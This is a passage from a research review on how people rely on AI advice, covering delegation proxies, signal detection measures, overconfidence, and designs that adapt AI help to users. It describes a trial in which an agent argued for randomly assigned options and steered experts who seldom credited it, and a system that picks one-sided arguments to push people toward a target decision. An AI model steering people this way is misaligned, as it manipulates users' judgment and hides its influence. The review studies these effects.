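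The training and test steps came from separate sessions, but they may have involved the same people and tasks. The test data also left out users who never stepped in. After stepping in, some people handed control back and others finished the task themselves, so a model trained on some users' habits may predict new users' behaviour less accurately.

### Predicting where people expect an AI to succeed

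Before people delegate a new task to an AI, they guess how well it will do from what they have seen it do on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from one task to another the human generalisation function. To learn it, they collected 18,972 responses to pairs of questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered the other and could revise their estimate.

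The proxy receives the text of both questions and whether the model got the second one right, and predicts whether people will change their estimate. The researchers tested several versions on 492 question pairs and scored each by the probability that it ranks a pair that changed people's estimates above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.50. A proxy given only whether the model had answered correctly scored 0.60, and one also given whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. BERT, a small language model from 2018, scored 0.81 after training on the responses, and GPT-4 scored 0.64.

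People therefore generalise in fairly predictable ways, but the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about whether larger models are worse at predicting them. BERT was trained on over 18,000 responses, while GPT-4 was given ten examples. Llama 2, which is larger than BERT and had the same training, scored 0.79. The test pairs may also have favoured BERT, because Vafa and colleagues used a version of it to select them. They took two thirds from the pairs it rated most likely to change people's estimates and one third from those it rated least likely. Ordinary pairs, with less extreme ratings, would probably be harder to predict.

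The proxy also predicted that people respond more to failure than to success. On random pairs, it predicted an average 46% chance that they would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

If people generalise badly, a more capable AI can give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve a multivariable problem may reasonably assume that it can solve single-variable problems too. If she gives it equal numbers of all three types, it will get a third of them wrong. She would use the first model only for arithmetic, so she would get no wrong answers from it.

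Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight language models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when right and wrong answers counted equally, and worst when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence. The evidence is weak, because the models' scores under the 99-fold weighting ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. These scores imply that people would give each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong. Overconfidence therefore seems to be a problem with all eight, not mainly with the most capable.

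### Language models in the role of users

The most flexible proxy is a language model that is given a description of the situation and asked to answer as a user would. It needs no data on the person or the task, so a developer could try out a hundred designs in an afternoon. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether the model's answers resemble people's.

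They repeated Rel-A.I., a 2025 experiment in which 50 people saw a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI's answer without seeing the rest of it or look the answer up themselves, which makes the choice a form of delegation. The table gives average reliance across five subjects for people and for two of the models, and its last row compares reliance between subjects.

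| | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certain wording** | 86.7% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
| **Moderately certain wording** | 54.3% | 33.2% | 22.4% |
| **Unsure wording** | 9.4% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| **Mathematics minus law, certain wording** | 6.8 points | 9.8 points | 53.4 points |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates of the four models in the main comparison, but still missed them by 22.5 points on average. It missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat of the human study would miss these differences by about 3.5 points through chance alone, if each decision is independent.

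Assuming that the subject makes no difference would give an error of 4.6 points, which is lower than every model's error in this comparison and close to the 3.5 points expected from a repeat with real people. The differences between subjects are so small that they can barely be measured with 50 participants, so they are a poor test of a proxy. The effect of wording is larger and therefore a better test. People's reliance fell by 77 points between certain and unsure wording, while Mistral Small's fell by only 32. Both models in the table put the three kinds of wording in the right order, so they might help a developer choose which wording to test first, but not predict how much the wording matters.

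Telling models to play different kinds of user did not solve the problem. With these instructions, the small model Phi 3.5's average error against the human rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

Wang and Hu used only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, all several generations old. The closest test of stronger models concerns how users behave in conversation, not whether they rely on an answer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers who needed an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They scored similarity from 0 to 100, based on how users conversed, how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.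 The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly less than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

More capable models were therefore not reliably better at simulating users. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 for how it reacted to the agent's mistakes, close to the 93.5 for people. This part of the index is the most relevant to reliance, but it measures things like emotional language and changes of approach, not whether the customer accepted a wrong answer.

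Zhou and colleagues found that the simulated customers were too cooperative, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. In the Rel-A.I. replication, most models relied on the AI much less than people did, though Phi 3.5 relied on it more. A developer therefore can't correct for the error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a design that does well with simulated users may still fail some groups of real users.

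### When the AI changes

A proxy for unaided decisions should be the type of proxy least affected by a change of AI, because it learns from decisions people made without the AI. It can still become outdated if using the AI makes people better or worse at the task.

Proxies for acceptance are more fragile, because acceptance can depend on how often the AI advises. TeamRules learns how readily a person accepts advice from an AI that advises on every case, then uses this to build an adviser that speaks only sometimes. In the abstention experiment with financial decisions, self-rated experts accepted 38% of the advice from an AI that always advised and 53% from one that sometimes abstained. A difference this large could change when the adviser speaks. Suppose advice that contradicts the person has a 60% chance of being right, so that accepting it brings an average gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and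 the effort of considering it is counted as a loss of 0.1. At the 38% acceptance rate, the expected benefit is 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076, which is less than 0.1, so the adviser would withhold the advice. At the 53% rate, the benefit is 0.106, and the advice would be worth giving.

A filter for code suggestions can also prevent the collection of data needed to update it. If it hides a type of suggestion that programmers used to reject, and a new model then gets much better at that type, the records will not reflect the improvement because programmers never see those suggestions. Showing a small random share of the hidden suggestions would reveal the change, but it would also cause some unwanted interruptions.

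Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they come to understand language models better, and recommend collecting new responses over time. Developers could test any of these proxies whenever they replace a model, by recording the proxy's predictions before the release and comparing them with what users do in the following weeks.

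## How people reject wrong suggestions, and why they often do not

A proxy that predicts how often a radiologist will accept the AI's findings doesn't show whether she accepts the right ones. If she rejects most of its wrong findings, she may be good at spotting errors, or she may reject most of its findings, right or wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure discrimination, the ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones, separately from a general readiness to accept.

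### Discrimination and readiness to accept

*Beyond AI advice* applies the theory to cases where the AI contradicts a person's own answer. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct suggestions she then adopts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong ones she adopts. Two quantities follow from these rates:

Discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Response bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

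The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who adopts correct and wrong suggestions equally often has a *d*′ of zero. A negative *c* means they tend to accept advice, and a positive *c* means they tend to reject it.

A radiologist who adopts 60% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones has a *d*′ of 0.51 and a *c* of zero. A colleague who adopts 90% of correct suggestions and 78% of wrong ones has the same *d*′, but her *c* is −1.03. She distinguishes correct suggestions from wrong ones equally well but is much more willing to accept both.

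How accurate a person is with advice also depends on her own accuracy *a* and the AI's accuracy *p*. If her errors are unrelated to the AI's, and she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it, she is right with probability

*ap* + *a*(1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*pH*.

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where she rejects a wrong suggestion, and where she corrects her mistake by adopting the AI's answer. With *a* = 0.70, *p* = 0.80, *H* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.40, her accuracy is 0.560 + 0.084 + 0.144 = 0.788, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the AI. If she adopts only 30% of the wrong suggestions, her accuracy rises to 0.802, just above the AI's.

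The table compares these cases with the colleague's and adds a less accurate AI.

| Suggestions adopted when the AI contradicts her | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **60% of correct, 40% of wrong** | 0.788 | 0.696 |
| **60% of correct, 30% of wrong** | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| **90% of correct, 78% of wrong** | 0.807 | 0.644 |
| **All** | 0.800 | 0.600 |

With the better AI, the colleague does best, even though she adopts most of the wrong suggestions. The AI contradicts her correctly in 24% of cases and wrongly in 14%, so she gains more from accepting its suggestions than she loses. With the worse AI, the same habit makes her less accurate than she would be alone. Being better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones helps with either AI, but how readily someone should accept suggestions depends on how good the AI is.

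The formula leaves out the case where an AI misleads a person by repeating her mistake. She then has no disagreement to notice, as happened to some of the trivia teams when their AI teammate confirmed a wrong answer.

### Judging separately and combining the answers

A hospital could avoid relying on people's ability to judge advice by not showing them any. *Beyond AI advice* tests such a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie. With the accuracies used above and a tie-breaker who is also right 70% of the time, the tree would be right with probability

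0.7 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.7 = 0.826.

This is better than any result in the table, but it requires that people's errors have nothing to do with the AI's.

The researchers compared the tree with ordinary advice using ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying lesions found in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

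People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often the AI's answer prevailed in those cases. The last two rows are calculated from the rates above them.

| | Person sees the AI's advice | Tie-breaker judges alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer prevails when it is correct** | 34% | 71% |
| **AI's answer prevails when it is wrong** | 20% | 53% |
| **Discrimination (*d*′)** | 0.43 | 0.48 |
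| **Response bias (*c*)** | 0.63 | −0.31 |

The paper gives two reasons why advice did worse: people are poor at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, and they accept too little of the AI's advice. The averages mostly support the second reason. Tie-breakers, who had no first answer of their own to defend, were barely better than advised people at telling correct AI answers from wrong ones, but they sided with the AI far more often.

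Tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers because cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. If a tie-breaker in the earlier example sided with the AI at the rates in the table, the tree's accuracy would fall from 0.826 to 0.796, slightly below that of the AI alone.

In the real data, the AI contradicted people correctly in about 21% of all cases and wrongly in about 13%. With advice, people ended up right in 34% of the first group and 80% of the second, which together make up about 17.5% of all cases. The tree was right in about 21% of all cases when the AI contradicted people, and a rule that always took the AI's answer would have done equally well. On average, the tie-breaker seems to have added little to the AI alone.

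That average covers AIs of very different quality, from one that was correct on 52% of news headlines to one that was correct on 87% of hotel reviews. Always following the AI would work poorly for the headlines. People can use the tree without knowing how good the AI is, and where advised people already outperformed the AI, the tree did even better than they did.

The tree also takes more human effort, because it needed a tie-breaker in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for spotting fake hotel reviews. Less skilled people benefited most, gaining 8 points more from the tree than from advice, compared with 1.9 points for the most skilled. But they gained only if the tie-breaker was at least moderately skilled, so a hospital would want a senior radiologist to settle disagreements between the AI and a junior one.

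The researchers paired decisions that people had made alone and calculated what the tree would have decided, so no one in these datasets broke a tie. A radiologist who knows she is settling a dispute may take more care over the scan, or may guess which answer came from the AI.

The two reasons for failure have different remedies. People judging whether hotel reviews were genuine were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. People judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, so only getting much better at telling right advice from wrong would have helped.

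Explanations did not reliably provide it. Four of the datasets included a total of 16 versions in which the AI also explained its answers. The tree was clearly more accurate than explained advice in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. The three in which it was worse were all versions of the hotel task, where the tie-breakers were little better than chance.

### More information, more acceptance

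An explanation can raise accuracy without helping people recognise errors, as the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows. The experiment had four groups of 60 people. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict, one saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, one saw a written explanation, and one saw both the separate verdicts and the explanation.

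Across all four groups, participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to remove one. But the AI was right on 75% of the cars, which means participants rejected about 28% (20.8/75) of its correct suggestions and about 39% (9.7/25) of its wrong ones, showing a limited ability to tell them apart.

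The next table gives the results for each group, with *d*′ calculated from the published percentages.

| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | *d*′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall verdict** | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| **Separate verdicts added** | 72.1% | 36.4% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| **Explanation added** | 71.9% | 40.0% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| **Both added** | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

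Accuracy rose by five points from the first group to the last, mainly because participants agreed more often with the AI, which was right three quarters of the time. If the AI had been right only half the time and participants had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been 55.8% in the first group and 56.4% in the last.

The separate verdicts had the clearest effect on acceptance. They raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. Explanations also led people to follow more correct advice, but did not detectably change how much wrong advice they rejected.

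Participants followed the AI more when the two separate verdicts agreed and behaved much as before when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, by warning people that the overall verdict might be wrong. However, the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, and ignoring conflicts did participants no harm. In other settings, two sources that agree are often more likely to be right, so participants were applying a sensible rule where it didn't work.

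The study could have missed a small gain in discrimination, because each participant saw only four wrong suggestions, or 240 per group. These rates also differ from the hit and false alarm rates in *Beyond AI advice*, because participants here saw the advice from the start, so following it only means agreeing with it. The *d*′ values therefore combine skill at judging advice with skill at judging cars.

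### Cognitive surrender

People may also fail to reject wrong suggestions because they don't examine them. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Cognitive surrender is part of a larger theory in which Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is artificial and operates outside the brain.

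Three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to bring a quick but wrong answer to mind. The best known asks for the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI, and the researchers secretly varied whether it was right. Access to the AI raised accuracy when it was right and lowered accuracy when it was wrong.

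This pattern shows that people relied on the AI, but it would also appear if they weighed its advice with some care. The radiologist who is right 70% of the time alone, and adopts 60% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, is right 88% of the time when the AI is right and 42% when it is wrong. Accuracy would fall below 70% when the AI is wrong unless the radiologist rejected every wrong suggestion. Evidence of surrender has to come from how little people checked, and even then they may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

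The effect on confidence is harder to explain as the result of carefully weighing the AI's suggestions. Participants who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor incentives eliminated this pattern.

### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who suspects that the AI is wrong may have no better answer. In many real decisions, she can decline to answer. A radiologist, for example, can report that a scan is inconclusive and order another. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined.

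In five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer. From the second experiment on, they showed participants only wrong answers that the model had already produced.

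In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested financial incentives. Some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table gives percentages, with correct answers shown as a share of all questions.

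| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined: payment rule explained once** | 17 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| **Declined: reminder at every question** | 32 | 41 | 2 | 8 |
| **Declined: reminder, and AI answer always shown** | 35 | 39 | 1 | 7 |
| **Correct: payment rule explained once** | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| **Correct: reminder at every question** | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
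| **Correct: reminder, and AI answer always shown** | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

When no money was involved, correct answers fell by more than half with the AI. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right, as well as using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the experiment that asked about confidence, participants without the AI or money had an average confidence of 30 out of 100, close to the 28% they got right. With the AI, average confidence was 76, but only 10% of answers were right.

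Bad advice also cost people money. In the experiment with a reminder at every question, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer makes people require less certainty before responding. The results are also consistent with people requiring as much certainty as before but holding a mistaken belief about the AI. Participants who had both the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at about 74. Someone who really had a 74% chance of being right should answer, because she would gain almost 5 cents on average. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that trust in the AI could explain the result and that their data can't separate the possible mechanisms.

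The questions were also misleading, because people who had seen chatbots answer film questions well had some reason to trust this one. The researchers tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. No one has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. With such an AI, answering more questions could be an improvement.

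### Where incentives helped

Having money at stake made participants more careful with the AI's answers but restored little of their willingness to decline. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, participants with money at stake did so for 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 in the experiment with reminders. Some of their gain in accuracy may therefore have come from not seeing the AI's wrong answers.

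The experiment that always displayed the AI's answer rules out this explanation, because financial incentives still doubled the share of correct answers there, from 7% to 14%. If the AI is always wrong, the formula for accuracy with advice reduces to *a*(1 − *F*), where *a* is accuracy without the AI and *F* is the false alarm rate. People without the AI were right 27% of the time, so the implied false alarm rate fell from about 0.74 without incentives to about 0.48 with them. In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, people adopted only about 20% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, perhaps because many had already committed to an answer or had more relevant knowledge.

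Because every suggestion was wrong, the experiments can't show whether money made people better at telling wrong suggestions from correct ones. Participants may have become better at spotting invented answers or warier of the AI in general. With an AI that is usually right, general wariness would lower accuracy. Separating the two explanations would require mixing correct suggestions with wrong ones and checking whether money also made people reject the correct ones.

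Reminding people of the payment rule may matter too. Money did not significantly increase how often people declined when the researchers explained the rule only once, but it did when they repeated it at every question. The reminders may not be the only cause, because the researchers also dropped the confidence ratings in that experiment, and those ratings may have encouraged people to guess. None of the three experiments supported the researchers' prediction that the AI would weaken the effect of money on declining. The stakes were only 10 cents per question, and larger stakes might have a larger effect.

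### Decisions with no right answer

All of these measures require someone to know which suggestions were wrong. In much expert work, nobody knows, because the evidence supports more than one answer. For example, an analyst assessing whether a farming programme works can measure output per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, and a competent colleague could defend either choice.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty people with experience in causal analysis each spent about an hour working with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four decisions about the analysis and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four decisions as the measure of output,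 the statistical method, which farms to include, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its assigned option but had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

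None of this counts as overreliance, because neither option was wrong. For the same reason, the hit rate, the false alarm rate and the AI's accuracy are all undefined. A reviewer looking for mistakes also cannot find any in an analysis that only measures output per hectare.

Researchers can still measure influence, by comparing what people choose when the agent favours one option with what they choose when it favours the other:

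P(choose A | agent favours A) − P(choose A | agent favours B).

If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, they choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when it favours the other. The difference is 72 percentage points, which matches the paper's estimate. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement and a difference of zero. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions, and participants would have made the same choice either way in the other 28%.

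Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German technology site KIberblick. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of the agent's disagreement at 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when it agreed with them. But in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, so many people may have had no view to give up.

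The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The option the agent favoured at that step shifted recommendations by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for all the decisions combined predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, a difference of about ten of the 50 participants. The agent may have influenced recommendations mostly through the earlier choices, which determined the results participants saw.

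Researchers can also compare people's accounts of their decisions with the agent's measured influence. When participants had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may have been persuaded and made the arguments their own, or they may have gone along without much thought. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

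Accepting the agent's choice can be reasonable for an individual analyst. If two options are equally good, for example, it saves effort without lowering expected quality. But if many analysts accept the choices of the same agent, those who would have disagreed with one another could reach the same conclusion, and readers could mistake this for independent confirmation. KIberblick reports that an agent without an assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

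The size of the effect may be specific to this trial. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, the data were synthetic, and participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Almost a third had two years of experience in analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. The trial also compared participants' choices when the agent argued for one side with their choices when it argued for the other, so it doesn't show what they would have chosen alone, or whether a human colleague who spoke first would have influenced them as much.

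## Designing an AI around a model of the user's choice

A developer who can predict which cases people will delegate, and which advice they will accept, can design the AI around those predictions. The developer can train a classifier to optimize the team's payoff, or have the AI give advice only when a learned model predicts that it will help. The developer can also build an AI for only the cases people will delegate, or change what it shows each person as their trust changes. Someone could also use the same predictions to get people to accept advice that isn't good for them.

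### Building an AI for the cases people delegate

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses delegation when a person and an AI agent have different information. For example, a shopper knows how urgently she needs a coat but not how prices are moving, while her shopping agent has the price data but doesn't know how urgent the purchase is. She can't distinguish two purchases that differ only in the state of the market, so she must delegate both or neither. Greenwood and colleagues call a group of cases that the person can't tell apart a category. The shopper compares the agent's average loss in each category with her own, and delegates the category if the agent's loss is lower.

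Suppose the right price is a base price plus *x*₁ + *x*₂. The shopper knows *x*₁, which is 1 if the purchase is urgent and 0 if it isn't. The machine's input is *x*₂, which is 1 if prices are rising and 0 if they aren't. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other, and the loss is the squared difference between the price chosen and the right one. Deciding alone, the shopper does best by adding *x*₁ + 0.5 to the base price. This is always off by 0.5, so the loss is 0.25. The most accurate machine adds *x*₂ + 0.5 and has the same loss. A second machine adds only *x*₂, as if no purchase were ever urgent.

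| Average loss | Shopper alone | Most accurate machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not urgent (*x*₁ = 0)** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Urgent (*x*₁ = 1)** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **All purchases** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Shopper and machine together** | | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The most accurate machine never does better than the shopper, so it doesn't help her. The second machine has twice the loss of the first when used alone, but it is perfect when the purchase isn't urgent. The machine has no information about urgency, but the shopper does, and she delegates only the purchases that aren't urgent. This reduces the team's loss to 0.125.

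The gain can be much larger. In an example with four categories on each side, Greenwood and colleagues design the machine without regard to the one category the person already handles perfectly. By their figures, this reduces the team's loss from 54.5 to 5.3. They also prove that the most accurate machine can be worse than the best delegate by an arbitrarily large factor.

These results assume that people know whether they or the machine does better in each category and always choose accordingly. Suppose the shopper makes the wrong choice in a share *q* of cases. Keeping a purchase she should delegate adds 0.25 to the loss, and delegating one she should keep adds 0.75, so the team's loss with the second machine is 0.125 + 0.5*q*. If she is wrong more than a quarter of the time, she would do better with the most accurate machine, whose loss is 0.25 whatever she delegates. People may well be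 that inconsistent, since participants in the delegation experiment by Biswas and colleagues often acted against their own estimates. Greenwood and colleagues note that a developer could add a preference for control or a dislike of AI to the model, but that their results might then not hold.

### Finding the best delegate

To find the best delegate, a developer has to decide which categories the machine should handle and then optimise it for those alone. If a person knows six yes-or-no facts about each case, there are 64 categories and about 18 quintillion ways to choose which ones to delegate. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no method can do it for every task in time that grows only polynomially with the number of possible cases.

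The problem is easier for some tasks. It is tractable when the person's information and the machine's are independent and the right action is the sum of a part that depends on each. In the simplest version, the developer can sort the categories by the person's part of the sum. The best set is then an unbroken run in that order, which leaves only 2,080 runs to compare for 64 categories. The problem is also tractable when either the person or the machine has only a few facts that the other lacks. For any task, a developer can quickly check whether some machine would let the team avoid all loss.

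Developers could also improve a delegate by trial and error. The maker of a flight-booking agent might release a general version, find that people use it only for personal travel, redesign it for that, and repeat. The team's results never get worse from one version to the next, but the process can stop before reaching the best delegate. In the shopping example it never starts, because the shopper has no reason to use the first machine.

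Greenwood and colleagues simulated this process, without human participants, on 1,000 random tasks for each combination of one to six facts per side. The process found the best delegate in 26% of tasks when the person had six facts and the machine had one, and in 86% when the person had one and the machine had six. When both had many facts, it usually came close to the best result even if it didn't reach it. But all of the tasks were additive, and an efficient method already exists for that kind, so the simulations provide little evidence about the hard tasks.

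### Adapting help to a person's trust

An AI can also adapt while someone is using it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople, who answered science questions with two options, and doctors, who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

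People's trust in the AI predicted which kind of mistake they made next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% at other times.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They report that the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and that the counterarguments reduced overreliance by 10–23% when it was high. Always showing either kind worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate. Making people wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing a false ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when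 trust was low.

In a final experiment, 60 laypeople answered science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them got the adaptive help. The error rates cover cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

| | No adaptation | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct advice rejected, low trust** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Wrong advice accepted, high trust** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
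| **Sum of both error rates, low or high trust** | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| **Accuracy, low or high trust** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The error rates add up to 100% minus the gap between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. That gap rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points, which suggests that people became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. However, each group had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The help may also have changed how often people's trust was low or high, so the moments compared in the two groups may not be alike.

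A bigger obstacle is that the AI was told how much people trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of right and wrong answers, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None scored above 0.50 at detecting moments of low or high trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A real tool would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust it. High trust is also not always a problem, since people should usually follow an AI that is much better than they are at the task.

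### Choosing which arguments to show

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted what the help said to a prediction of how each person would respond. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, and saw recommendations from an AI that was right 76% of the time on incomes and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short comment on each fact about a case, such as the person's education, suggesting how that fact might have led to the AI's recommendation. In a first experiment with 284 people, neither showing all the comments nor showing them one by one in random order significantly improved decisions.

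The researchers then built a system that selects the comments in three steps:

1. **Set a target.** The system predicts what a person would decide alone and combines this with the AI's recommendation to produce a target decision, meant to be more accurate than either.
2. **Model the response.** A second model represents the person's current view as a hidden state, which changes with each comment and with whether she agrees with it. It predicted final decisions correctly 74% of the time for incomes and 71% for reoffending.
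3. **Choose a comment.** The system picks the comment with the greatest expected effect on the chance that she makes the target decision, including the effect of comments that could follow. It stops when no further comment would help.

The value of a comment is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the target decision after the comment divided by the probability before it. If the radiologist has a 40% chance of making the target decision and a comment would raise this to 60%, the comment's value is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A comment that lowered the chance to 30% would have a value of −0.29.

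Li and colleagues tested the system on new participants, 447 on the income task and 397 on the reoffending task, divided among six groups. Those who saw the selected comments relied significantly less on wrong recommendations than every other group that had the AI's help. Underreliance mostly did not change. They were significantly more accurate than most other groups, but on the reoffending task they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's recommendation. They also read fewer comments, about 3.0 per case on the income task compared with 4.9 when the order was random. A follow-up experiment gave all groups about the same number of comments, and the selected ones still led to better decisions.

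The system worked largely by presenting one side of the case. On the income task, 64% of the comments it selected supported the AI's recommendation when the target matched that recommendation, compared with 11% when the target differed. On the reoffending task, the figures were 69% and 15%. This selectivity helps people if the target is right, but the system is just as selective when the target is wrong.

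### Staying silent to keep people's attention

Unnecessary advice can make people ignore advice they need. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) designed an AI that stays silent on some cases for this reason. In their model, a person follows advice with probability θ, called her engagement. After advice on a case she would have got right anyway, engagement falls to θ(1 − η). After advice that corrects a mistake, it rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. With η = 0.3, someone who starts by following all advice will follow only 17% of it after five unnecessary pieces in a row.

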